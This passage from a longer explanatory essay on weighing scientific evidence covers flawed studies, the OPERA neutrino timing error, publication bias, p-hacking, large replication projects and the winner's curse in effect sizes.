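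Allowing for the chance that a study is flawed can lead us to reject something true. Jaynes gives the example of meteorites, which educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed as folklore because stones falling from the sky seemed absurd. After a fall at L'Aigle in 1803, French scientists could examine the fragments for themselves, and opinion changed. Similarly, when Jaynes claimed that a new method of signal analysis improved resolution by orders of magnitude, others at first found it easier to believe that the claim was irresponsible. Jaynes and Larry Bretthorst won them over by giving away the software so that doubters could run it on their own data. In both cases, people had good reason to doubt the first report, and were persuaded once they no longer had to rely on the people who made it.

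### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same argument about reports on possible catastrophes. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

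If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster in that case, the disaster's total probability is just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

For a study, X is a positive result when the claim is false. The first term is then the chance of an ordinary false positive, and the second is f × b. A p-value of one in a billion also holds only if the experiment is sound.

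Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an argument can mean the risk is lower than reported, but point out that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly all the room for error is above it. They also allow for a flaw in their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report gave.

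Their main example shows that flaws can remain in careful work for years. A particle collider at Brookhaven, in the US, ran for five years under a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed, so its survival alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reverse the conclusion.

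A second, independent argument reduces the problem as a second study does, because both would have to fail. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider that used three such arguments. The first was that the black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have done any damage the collider could do. If that was wrong too, the long lives of dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Each argument has weaknesses, but the three together are much stronger than a more precise version of any one of them.

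### The faster-than-light neutrinos

Physicists built the OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, to study how neutrinos change from one type to another. It could also time neutrinos over the 730 kilometres from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported, from 16,111 detected neutrinos, that neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the team allowed another 7.4 for known sources of systematic error. The result was six standard deviations from the speed of light, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in a billion.

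The team had been careful. It had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres and kept the final timing corrections out of the analysis until all the calibrations were finished. A German metrology institute had independently checked the link between the clocks at the two sites. Even so, Adam and colleagues said they would keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects", and declined to offer a theoretical interpretation. CERN's announcement, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, called for independent measurements.

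The flaw model shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a physicist thought a measurement this careful had a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that would make neutrinos seem this fast. The Bayes factor could then be no more than about 1,000. If the physicist had initially given faster-than-light neutrinos a one in a million chance, the result would raise that to about one in a thousand at most.

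In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of protons. CERN's earlier bursts had lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the physicists could not tell when any single neutrino had set out and had to compare the overall timing of departures and arrivals. The new bursts lasted only 3 nanoseconds. Twenty neutrinos arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds. The repeat ruled out errors in handling the long bursts, but it used the same detector and clock. If a third of the suspected errors had involved the long bursts, ruling those errors out would have raised the ceiling from about 1,000 to about 1,500.

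In February 2012 the team found two possible faults. One, in an oscillator, would have made the neutrinos seem too slow. The other was in the connector of an optical fibre that carried the GPS signal to OPERA's master clock, and would have made them seem too fast. By June, CERN was attributing the original result to a faulty part of the fibre-optic timing system.

ICARUS, a neighbouring detector at Gran Sasso, had meanwhile timed seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported that they arrived an average of 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. This is consistent with the speed of light. ICARUS shared OPERA's beam and much of its GPS link, but it had its own detector and readout,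 and its time signal did not pass through OPERA's master clock, so a fault in those parts of OPERA would not have affected its result.

ICARUS measured seven neutrinos, compared with OPERA's 16,111. But ICARUS could match each of its neutrinos to a 3-nanosecond pulse, so its total uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, almost the same as OPERA's. The results differed by about 60 nanoseconds, more than four times their combined uncertainty. At least one of the experiments almost certainly had a flaw, whatever the true speed of neutrinos.

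The measurements alone did not show which experiment was wrong. If we treat both sets of errors as normally distributed and compare the speed of light with the speed that OPERA reported, OPERA's data favoured the higher speed by about 65 million to 1, and ICARUS's data favoured the speed of light by about 35 million to 1. Taken at face value, the two results nearly cancel out. If the experiments were equally likely to be flawed, the choice between them would depend almost entirely on the prior, which strongly favoured the speed of light. ICARUS therefore did not need to be a better experiment than OPERA to settle most physicists' doubts.

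Other evidence also contradicted OPERA's result. Cohen and Glashow had argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by producing electron-positron pairs. The ICARUS team looked for such pairs and found none, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. This conceptual replication needed no clock, so a timing fault could not have affected it, though it depended on Cohen and Glashow's theory.

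In May 2012 ICARUS timed 25 more neutrinos with better equipment. Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, in *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity* (2012), found that they arrived 0.10 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.67 nanoseconds. In June, CERN announced that all four experiments timing neutrinos at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, now had measurements consistent with the speed of light.

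### Estimating the risk of a flaw

The model's weakest part is that nobody knows f or b. Retractions give a starting point for f. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers in which about 0.006% had been retracted. The analysis suggested that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. These rates are a lower limit on f, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

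Surveys and audits suggest higher figures. In pooled surveys cited by *The Replication Crisis*, about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and about 14% said they knew of colleagues who had falsified data. These figures cover whole careers, so the rate per study should be lower. Ord and colleagues also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. Most were slips in rounding or copying, which would seldom turn a negative result into a positive one. Counting these errors would raise f a lot, but their b would be very low.

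Physics allows a more direct check, because later measurements can show how wrong earlier ones were. According to *The Replication Crisis*, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties were off by more than their 98% confidence intervals allowed, when only 2% should have been. If unrecognised errors explain the excess, about 5% of the estimates had one large enough to matter. In seven other sets of measurements, the median share outside the interval was 14%, which implies that about 12% had such an error. Most of these errors were probably much smaller than OPERA's, so the figures would greatly exaggerate the risk of a six-standard-deviation mistake. They are more relevant to results that only just reach significance.

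The Bayes factor depends mainly on the product of f and b, so we don't need to know them separately. Researchers can estimate this product by running their study where no effect is possible. A nap laboratory could keep both groups awake, label one of them "nappers" without telling the scorers, and count how often it gets a positive result. That would be 5% of the time if every study were sound, and 14% of the time if f were 0.2 and b were 0.5. These tests would miss any flaw that depends on people actually napping, such as nappers guessing the hypothesis and trying harder.

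Some critics use parapsychology to test the methods of science as a whole. If psychic powers do not exist, the field's positive results show how often ordinary methods find effects that aren't there. The comparison is informative for anyone who accepts that premise, but it doesn't separate false positives caused by flawed studies from those caused by selective reporting.

The next table shows how much depends on the values we choose.

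| f | b | One positive benchmark study | One study of unlimited size | Two independent positive benchmark studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 15 | 199 | 214 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 39 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 11 | 41 | 121 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 9 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 | 5.6 |

The Bayes factors vary a lot, so a figure like 5.3 deserves little trust. The comparison between designs is more robust, since in every row two modest studies with independent flaws provide more evidence than one study of unlimited size. With b at 0.5, the unlimited study provides more evidence only when f is below about 0.9%.

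### If the replicators are less skilled

Replicators may make more mistakes than the original team, which may have spent years learning a technique that the replicators are trying for the first time. The argument for giving a replication more weight depends on the replicators making fewer. If inexperience doubles their risk of a flaw to 0.4 and b stays at 0.5, a positive replication has a Bayes factor of only 3, or 1.6 bits of evidence, compared with 2.4 bits for the original.

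But inexperience often causes mistakes that hide an effect, such as a noisy room that keeps the nappers awake. Suppose 40% of replications go wrong in this way and report an effect only 5% of the time, the same rate as a sound study if naps did nothing. A positive replication then has a Bayes factor of 10, nearly twice the original's 5.3, even though the replicators are twice as likely to make a mistake. Because such mistakes mostly make a positive result less likely, they are a good reason to be cautious about a failed replication, but they don't justify dismissing a successful one.

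## Discount results that were selected before they were reported

We often hear about an original study because it found something, but so far we have assumed that we would hear about it whatever it found. If the nap team had seen no difference between its groups, it might never have written a paper, or journals might have rejected it. A team that preregisters a replication cannot change its analysis to suit the data, and the large replication projects report their results either way. The original study is therefore usually more exposed to selection than the replication.

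This selection can be strong. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) cites a 1959 survey of four leading psychology journals, in which 95% to 99% of the studies that ran a significance test had a positive result. If studies have 80% power, only about 80% of them should be positive even when every claim they test is true. Without selection, rates as high as the survey's would require nearly perfect power and nearly every tested claim to be true.

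### Three kinds of selection

Publication bias means that a result's chance of publication depends on what it shows. Suppose many teams each test a different claim about sleep once, and only those with positive results publish. If one published study is about naps and memory, the unpublished studies tested other claims, so they contain no data on naps and memory.

Unreported tests of the same claim are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of ten teams, the teams that didn't report their results have evidence about the claim we are judging.

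Researchers can also choose among analyses after seeing the data. The nap team might leave out people who had slept badly the night before, or count only words recalled in the right order, and keep whichever version gives a significant difference. This need not be dishonest, because each choice can look sensible and the team may not notice that the results influenced it.

Hunting for significance is usually called p-hacking. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish a fast kind, such as repeating an experiment until it works, from a slow kind, which makes small changes to the analysis. Slow p-hacking mostly turns near misses into significant results. Suppose every team with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 pushes it just below 0.05. The benchmark study's false-positive rate then doubles to 10%. Its power also rises,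 from 80% to 89%, because some near misses come from real effects. So the Bayes factor of a positive result falls from 16 to 8.9.

Slow p-hacking can make published effect sizes more accurate. When journals publish almost nothing but significant results, estimates that reach significance without p-hacking tend to be exaggerated, and the near misses that p-hacking makes significant bring the average down. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking reduced the bias from selective publication by as much as 54% in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid and economic growth. In their model, repeating an experiment until the result is significant always makes the bias worse. They also acknowledge that both kinds of p-hacking can add false positives, which matter more when the question is whether an effect exists.

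### The best of five analyses

Suppose the nap team gives its volunteers five different memory tests and reports only the one that worked best. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the tests are independent, each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If naps do nothing, the chance that at least one test is positive is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

If naps help, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The Bayes factor of the reported result is therefore 0.9997/0.226, or about 4.4, instead of 16, and its weight falls from 4 bits to 2.1. The extra tests raise the chance of success whether or not naps help, but by a smaller factor if they do, because that chance was already 80%. With twenty tests, the Bayes factor would be only 1.6.

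Now a second team preregisters a replication using the one test that the original team reported. If that test fails, the replicators cannot switch to another, so a positive result keeps its Bayes factor of 16. A claim that starts at 10% rises to 33% after the original and 89% after the replication. The replication provides more evidence here because its team had only one chance to succeed. If the original team had named its test in advance, its positive result would also have had a Bayes factor of 16. If the replicators had also reported the best of five tests, the claim would reach only 68% after both studies.

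The team did not report how many of its five tests worked, so the figure of 4.4 is an average over the possibilities. If it had reported all five and only one had worked, the results would have been evidence against the claim, by about 32 to 1. If four had worked, they would have favoured the claim by almost 14,000 to 1. Complete reporting can therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence from an original study.

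Different analyses of the same data set usually give correlated results, so trying five raises the false-positive rate less than running five independent tests would. If all five always agreed, trying them all would not raise it. But researchers may have far more than five options, and readers seldom know how many they tried.

### When selection cancels out

It may seem that publication bias must always weaken a published result. Whether it does depends on what the unpublished studies tested.

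Suppose the nap team had instead tested five unrelated claims, for example that naps improve memory, mood, appetite, balance and handwriting, each with a prior of 10%. If all five claims are false, the team has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. But if it reports that naps improve handwriting, that claim is 64% likely to be true, just as if the team had tested nothing else, because the other four tests did not give the handwriting claim more chances to pass.

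The same is true of a whole field. Suppose scientists test 1,000 unrelated claims once each, and 100 of them are true. Suppose also that journals publish every positive result but only one in 30 negative results.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 100 | 900 |
| Positive results, all published | 80 | 45 |
| Negative results | 20 | 855 |
| Negative results that journals publish | 0.7 | 28.5 |
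| All published results | 80.7 | 73.5 |

Of the 125 positive results, 80 are correct, which is 64%. The unpublished negative results make no difference to this figure. If journals had room for only half of the positive results, they would lose true and false ones in the same proportion. With s for the chance that a positive result gets published,

posterior odds = prior odds × (power × s) / (false-positive rate × s)

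and s cancels.

A published positive result still raises the probability that a claim is true to 64%, even though most published results are positive. Among published studies, 99% of those testing true claims are positive, as are 61% of those testing false claims, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of only 1.6. But publication is also evidence, because true claims get published more often. Among published claims, 52% are true, compared with 10% of all the claims tested. Starting from 52%, a Bayes factor of 1.6 gives 64% again. Combining that Bayes factor with the 10% prior would wrongly give 15%, because the Bayes factor accounts for publication but the prior does not.

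For the cancellation to work, the prior has to reflect all the claims that scientists tested, including those we never hear about. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, illustrates this with a simulation of 100,000 gene effects, from which a standard procedure picked out the 932 most striking results. Intervals that used the true distribution of effects contained the right value for 95% of the selected genes, as they should. Intervals that treated every effect size as equally plausible beforehand contained the right value for 95% of all the genes, but for only 65% of the selected ones.

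Cancellation fails when all the studies test the same claim. Suppose teams keep testing whether naps help memory until one of them gets a result published, with the same preference for positive results. A paper on naps will eventually appear whether or not naps help, so its existence is not evidence either way and the prior stays at 10%. The Bayes factor of 1.6 and the answer of 15% are now correct. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* makes a similar point, that selection matters even for a single published experiment because it can determine which paper on a topic we see.

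Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, prove both halves of this argument. When studies estimate unrelated effects, readers can update on a published result x as if there had been no selection. When every study estimates the same effect θ, they have to multiply the usual probability of the result by

p(x) / E[p(X) | θ]

where p(x) is the chance that a result of x gets published, and the denominator is the average chance of publication if the true effect is θ. The numerator is the same for every θ, so it drops out. The denominator does not, because large effects produce publishable results more often than small ones.

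Yekutieli illustrates the difference with a school where ability averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a test measures it with an error of the same size. Students who score above zero go to college. A college professor whose student scored 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5, the same as without selection, because the usual calculation already allows for the class being better than average. In a second case, a high school teacher's students each have a score above zero whatever their ability, as if they had retaken the test until they passed. For a student with a reported score of 1, the teacher should estimate only 0.10. Publication bias across unrelated claims is like the professor's case, while unreported attempts at one claim are like the retakes.

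A Bayesian who has all the data can ignore selection. Yekutieli quotes Dawid's reason, which is that posterior probabilities already take the data into account, so it makes no difference whether we chose a question before or after seeing the data. Some statisticians have argued that selection should therefore never matter to a Bayesian, but it does when teams have hidden some of their attempts, because we can't take into account results we haven't seen. It also matters when a team has adjusted its analysis, because the reported number is then no longer the result of the test the team describes.

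Before discounting an original study, we should ask how many chances there were to get a positive result for its claim. A journal's preference for positive results is a reason to discount the study only if there were also unreported attempts or flexible analysis, or if our prior came from published claims alone.

### The Reproducibility Project

Without selection, an original study and a replication of the same size are interchangeable, so the original should be the only one to succeed about as often as the replication is. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, only the original succeeded in about 62 pairs. The replication can have been the only success in at most three pairs, because only three of the 100 originals had reported a negative result.

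Andrews and Kasy turned this asymmetry into a way of measuring selection. If a and b are two possible results, then

(frequency of original b, replication a) / (frequency of original a, replication b) = p(b) / p(a)

A significant original followed by an insignificant replication involves the same two results as the reverse order, so any difference in how often the two orders occur must come from the chance of publishing the original. This assumes that the replications are not selected, which is reasonable for projects that report everything. Researchers applied this reasoning to the psychology project and a similar one in experimental economics, allowing for differences in sample size. They estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. A second method, which used only the original studies, gave similar answers.

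Selection differs between fields, so a reader should not apply psychology's discount everywhere. In research on whether minimum wages reduce employment, Andrews and Kasy found that significant negative effects were only about three times as likely to appear as insignificant results. In a set of studies on deworming and children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to appear, but the data were also compatible with no selection. Readers may also be unable to tell from published results how much selection there was. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which each result's chance of being reported equals the posterior probability that the true effect is positive. Selection of this kind can badly distort the evidence without being detectable.

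Etz and Vandekerckhove measured how much evidence the original study and the replication each provided in 72 pairs from the Reproducibility Project. They calculated Bayes factors comparing no effect with a range of possible effects, and counted a factor of at least 10 as strong evidence. Only the original studies needed correcting for publication bias, so they averaged those results over four models of how journals treat insignificant findings. In these models, journals publish insignificant findings as readily as significant ones, at a constant lower rate, less often as the p-value rises, or never.

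| | Pairs with strong evidence for an effect, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Originals at face value | 31 (43%) |
| Originals corrected for publication bias | 19 (26%) |
| Replications | 15 (21%) |

At face value, the originals provided strong evidence about twice as often as the replications. The correction removed three quarters of that gap. In 18 pairs, only one of the two studies provided strong evidence, and it was always the one with the larger sample. The benchmark would lead us to expect this once we allow for selection.

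The corrected Bayes factors are conditional on publication, like the 1.6 in the example above, so a reader should combine them with a prior for published claims. Using the lower prior for all claims psychologists test would discount the original studies too heavily, unless unreported attempts to test the same claims were common.

The analysis is also less damning than the headlines about the project. None of the 72 replications provided strong evidence of no effect, and in 46 pairs neither study provided strong evidence either way. These results depend partly on which hypotheses are compared. Etz explains in a blog post that an earlier version of the analysis compared no effect with an effect close to the original's size, and about 20% of the replications then strongly favoured no effect. Many of the replications were good evidence against an effect as large as the original had reported,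 but poor evidence against a smaller one.

### The SCORE replications

The largest recent test, from the SCORE programme, is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). Research teams attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They preregistered their plans, had them reviewed in advance, and used the original materials where they could. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the one originally reported.

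In the replications, 151 of the 274 claims (55%) showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and the success rate is 49% when each paper counts equally. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. The typical effect shrank by 82% when measured by the square of the correlation, which is the share of variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another.

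If the original effect sizes were accurate, low power does not explain a drop this large. Selection explains much of it. When results are selected for high estimates, replications tend to produce lower ones, a pattern known as the winner's curse. Some of the drop would have occurred even if journals had published everything, because SCORE chose only positive results to replicate. But Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant, so SCORE's choice excluded few claims, and most of the selection must have happened before SCORE began.

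About 10% of the papers had replications with a significant effect in the opposite direction. If there were no real effects and the replications were sound, we would expect only about 2.5%. Some original studies may have got the direction wrong by chance and then been selected because their results were significant. Others may have studied people or circumstances for which the effect really was different, and some replications may have been flawed. Selection therefore probably doesn't fully explain SCORE's results.

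Pooling a replication with the original study can let selection back in. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions of a successful replication, with success rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each original with its replication and testing whether the combined effect was significant. Pooling makes good use of the data when both studies are free of selection, but if the original was chosen for its positive result, the pooled estimate includes some of the luck that got it published. Tyner and colleagues warn that such measures may be useful only when it is safe to assume there was no selection.

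### Are replications selected too?

Replicators choose what to replicate. SCORE began with random samples of papers, but could only replicate studies for which it found a willing team with enough time and money. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The success rate may be too high or too low for the literature as a whole, depending on whether cheap studies are more or less reliable than expensive ones.

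Researchers' choice of which finding to replicate does not change the replication's Bayes factor. They choose before they have any data, so the choice cannot help a false claim succeed. But it can affect the prior. If researchers replicate only findings they have private reasons to doubt, a reader who knows this should start with a lower probability that the finding is true.

Selection after the results are known is more serious. Journals might prefer replications that overturn a famous finding, a preference Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto call "gotcha bias". Their model of publishing also includes a bias against all replications and the familiar bias against statistically insignificant results. Andrews and Kasy acknowledge that their method could fail if journals published replications only when they "debunk" earlier work.

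Hidden replications of a famous study all test the same claim, so selection among them does not cancel out. Suppose five teams repeat the nap study and we hear only that at least one of them failed. If naps help, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they don't, it is almost 100%. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.67, which lowers the claim's probability from 64% to 54%. A single failed replication that was preregistered and would have been reported either way has a Bayes factor of 0.21, which lowers the probability to 27%. A result picked out from five attempts is therefore weak evidence about the original claim, whether it is a failure or a success.

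Even a long run of published replications can mislead if journals keep favoring positive results. At the earlier rate of one in 30 negative results published, and with no record of how many teams tried, each published success has a Bayes factor of 1.6. Five in a row have a combined Bayes factor of about 11, which is less than that of one benchmark study when all results are published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models a scientific community that keeps testing a claim until the claim is accepted or rejected. In the model, underpublishing negative results can cause scientists to accept many false claims as facts, though they seldom reject true ones. Publishing more negative results reduced the acceptance of false claims in every case examined.

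Selective publication had advantages under some conditions in McElreath and Smaldino's model of research, and the 2016 paper accepts that it can keep too many researchers from working on claims that are probably false. Andrews and Kasy describe a journal that serves policymakers and can publish only a few studies. If most treatments don't work, its best policy is to publish only the studies that look promising. But each study in that example tests a different treatment, so readers don't need to adjust the published results for selection. The argument does not extend to replications of one treatment, where readers need to know about the failures.

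### When nobody reports a replication

If a study is famous and easy to repeat but nobody has reported a replication, what we can infer depends on which results people would have reported. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody has tried to replicate the nap study and a 50% chance that three teams have.

If teams report only successes, the probability of silence is 50.4% if naps help and 92.9% if they don't. Silence then has a Bayes factor of about 0.54 and lowers the probability that naps help from 64% to 49%. If teams report only failures, silence has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and raises that probability from 64% to 73%. If they report everything or nothing, silence has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change our minds, unless people's decision to try depended on whether naps help.

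Readers therefore need to know something about the field before they draw a conclusion from the lack of a published replication. The lack is a bad sign if journals reject failed replications but would welcome a successful one, and mildly reassuring if publishing a failure would establish a young researcher's reputation. Often it only means that nobody tried. The 1959 survey suggests that researchers rarely repeated an experiment once it was published.

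Chikina and Pegden (2022) go further in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* and show that a weak positive result can make a claim less likely to be true. They imagine a village whose inhabitants look for legendary animals in a nearby forest and put any photographs in a museum. If the museum has no pictures of an animal, perhaps nobody looked for it. If it has many blurry pictures and no clear ones, many people must have looked, and one of them should have got a clear picture if the animal were real.

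In their model, each claim has a level of interest that determines how many weak and strong studies people attempt, and we hear only about successes. Suppose weak studies have 20% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and strong ones have 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that claims attract ten attempts of each kind on average, but that interest varies widely (following an exponential distribution). If a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, that probability falls to about 12% if we hear of no successes. It falls to about 7% if we hear of one weak success and no strong ones, and to about 4% if we hear of two weak successes and no strong ones. Each weak success is a little more probable if the claim is true, but it also suggests that people were interested, which makes the lack of a strong success harder to explain if the claim is true.

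The paradox does not always occur. With g for power, a for the false-positive rate, and the subscripts w and s for weak and strong studies, Chikina and Pegden prove that in a model of this kind it occurs when

(mean level of interest) / (variance of interest) < (g_s × a_w − g_w × a_s) / (g_w − a_w)

For the paradox to arise in the example, the variance has to be more than about 3.5 times the mean, or about 20 times if the weak studies had the benchmark's 80% power. So the paradox mostly affects small studies on fashionable topics, and a solid original study will usually still count in favour of its claim.

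The result also depends on failures going unreported. If we learned the outcome of every attempt, a weak success would never count against a claim in this way. Chikina and Pegden warn against dismissing evidence just because we can imagine something better, since we nearly always can. They advise asking how hard a stronger study would have been. A small trial of a rare and invasive operation may be the best that anyone could do. An online survey that just reaches significance deserves more suspicion, because a much larger one would have cost little, and the same researchers or others may already have tried one.

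## Take account of the size of the effect

Selection also distorts the reported size of an effect. If naps have a very large true effect, almost any sound original study will show it, and a replication adds little. But a very large reported effect often comes from a small study that overestimated the effect by chance, and then we can learn a lot from a replication. Readers see only the reported effect, so they need some way to judge whether the true effect is large too.

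### The winner's curse

Suppose naps improve recall by 0.2 standard deviations, and a team tests about fifty people per group. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth, is then 0.2. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, which counts a difference in either direction, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.39, to be significant. The true effect is about half that, so the team can get a significant result in the right direction only by overestimating the effect.

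The study has about 17% power. The average significant estimate in the right direction is

d + SE × φ(z) / [1 − Φ(z)], with z = 1.96 − d/SE

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. Here z is 0.96, the fraction is 0.252/0.169, or 1.49, and the average is 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.49, which is about 0.5. The typical published success would be two and a half times too large.

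Replications as large as the original study, if reported whatever they show, will average 0.2, the true effect. Any single replication can still be well off, since 95% of them fall between −0.19 and 0.59. There is a 92% chance that a replication's estimate will be smaller than the original's statistically significant one, even though naps work as well as before and neither team has made a mistake. This is one reason why effects shrank so much in SCORE.

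The next table repeats the calculation for other true effects, with the same fifty people per group.

| True effect (d) | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Significant estimates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.47 | 9.4 times | 24% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.48 | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.50 | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.2 times | almost none |
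| 0.8 | 98% | 0.81 | 1.01 times | almost none |

In a study this small, significant estimates average about 0.5 whether the true effect is 0.05 or 0.2. The size of a significant estimate therefore mostly reflects the sample size, and we learn very little from it about how well naps work.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the exaggeration always falls as power rises, and that it grows as the significance threshold gets stricter. A strict threshold makes a single study more convincing evidence that an effect exists, but it makes the estimate of the effect's size worse. If the nap team needed p < 0.005, its significant estimates would average 0.64. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, geneticists see the same problem with their very strict threshold, as gene effects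 tend to be smaller in replications than in the studies that discovered them.

The curse appears whenever readers notice a result because it was significant, even if journals publish everything, so preregistering the original does not remove it. Replications escape it only if we hear about the failures too. If we looked only at successful replications of the nap study, they would also average 0.5. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* points out that journals do publish some insignificant findings, so the filter is weaker in practice than in the table. If journals published a third of all insignificant findings, the average published estimate of the nap effect would be about 0.27, but that would not help a reader looking at one of the significant papers.

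### Errors of size and direction

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a significant estimate can mislead, using concepts Gelman developed with Francis Tuerlinckx in 2000. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A Type S error is an error of sign, where a significant estimate points the wrong way. To calculate the exaggeration ratio or the probability of a Type S error, readers need a realistic guess at the true effect from outside the study. If they use the study's own estimate, any exaggeration in it will make the study look more reliable than it is.

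Their main example is a 2007 finding, from a survey of 2,972 people, that very attractive parents are more likely to have daughters. Of the first children of the most attractive group, 56% were girls, compared with 48% in the other groups. This difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But other research on sex ratios has mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, and up to 3 points during poverty and famine. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant estimate from this survey would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would be about eight times too large on average. If the true difference were 0.3 points, the chance of the wrong sign would be about 40%, and the estimate would be about 25 times too large on average.

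Low power also makes the result weak evidence that there is any effect. If beauty raised the chance of a daughter by 1 point, the survey would find a significant difference in the right direction 4.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% if beauty had no effect. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2, or 1 bit of evidence.

A replication of the same size would be just as weak. Gelman explained in a 2016 blog post that this is why he never suggested that the survey's author collect more samples of 3,000, which he thought would be a waste of time at best. A study would need about a million people to detect a difference of 0.1 points. A replication that is right on average is informative only if it is also large enough for the effect in question or uses better measurements.

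*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) criticizes these ideas, arguing that other tools serve the same purpose better, including the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. Lakens (2025) argues in a blog post, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, that Type S errors are conceptually incoherent because they amount to ordinary false positives under another name. Gelman replied there that the calculations show how selecting for significance affects estimates, and that he recommends them to others even though he rarely selects for significance in his own work.

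When comparing an original study with its replication, it is easier to start with the critical effect size, because calculating it doesn't require guessing the true effect. It was 0.39 for the nap study and about 6.5 points for the beauty survey. But a reader still needs outside knowledge to see that 6.5 points is implausibly large for an effect on the sex ratio and that 0.39 might be reasonable for the effect of a nap.

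### How large the exaggeration is in medicine

Medical trials are good for measuring the winner's curse because the Cochrane database of systematic reviews contains so many of them. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) used 23,747 trials to estimate that the median power to detect a treatment's true effect was 13%. Planners usually aimed for 80% or 90% power to detect a worthwhile benefit, but most treatments turned out to have less benefit than that, so the low median doesn't mean the planners miscalculated.

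A trial with 13% power that reaches significance exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. If we do not know a trial's power and it only just reaches significance, the typical exaggeration is a factor of 1.7. This is lower because trials with more power reach significance more often, so a significant trial probably had more power than the median trial.

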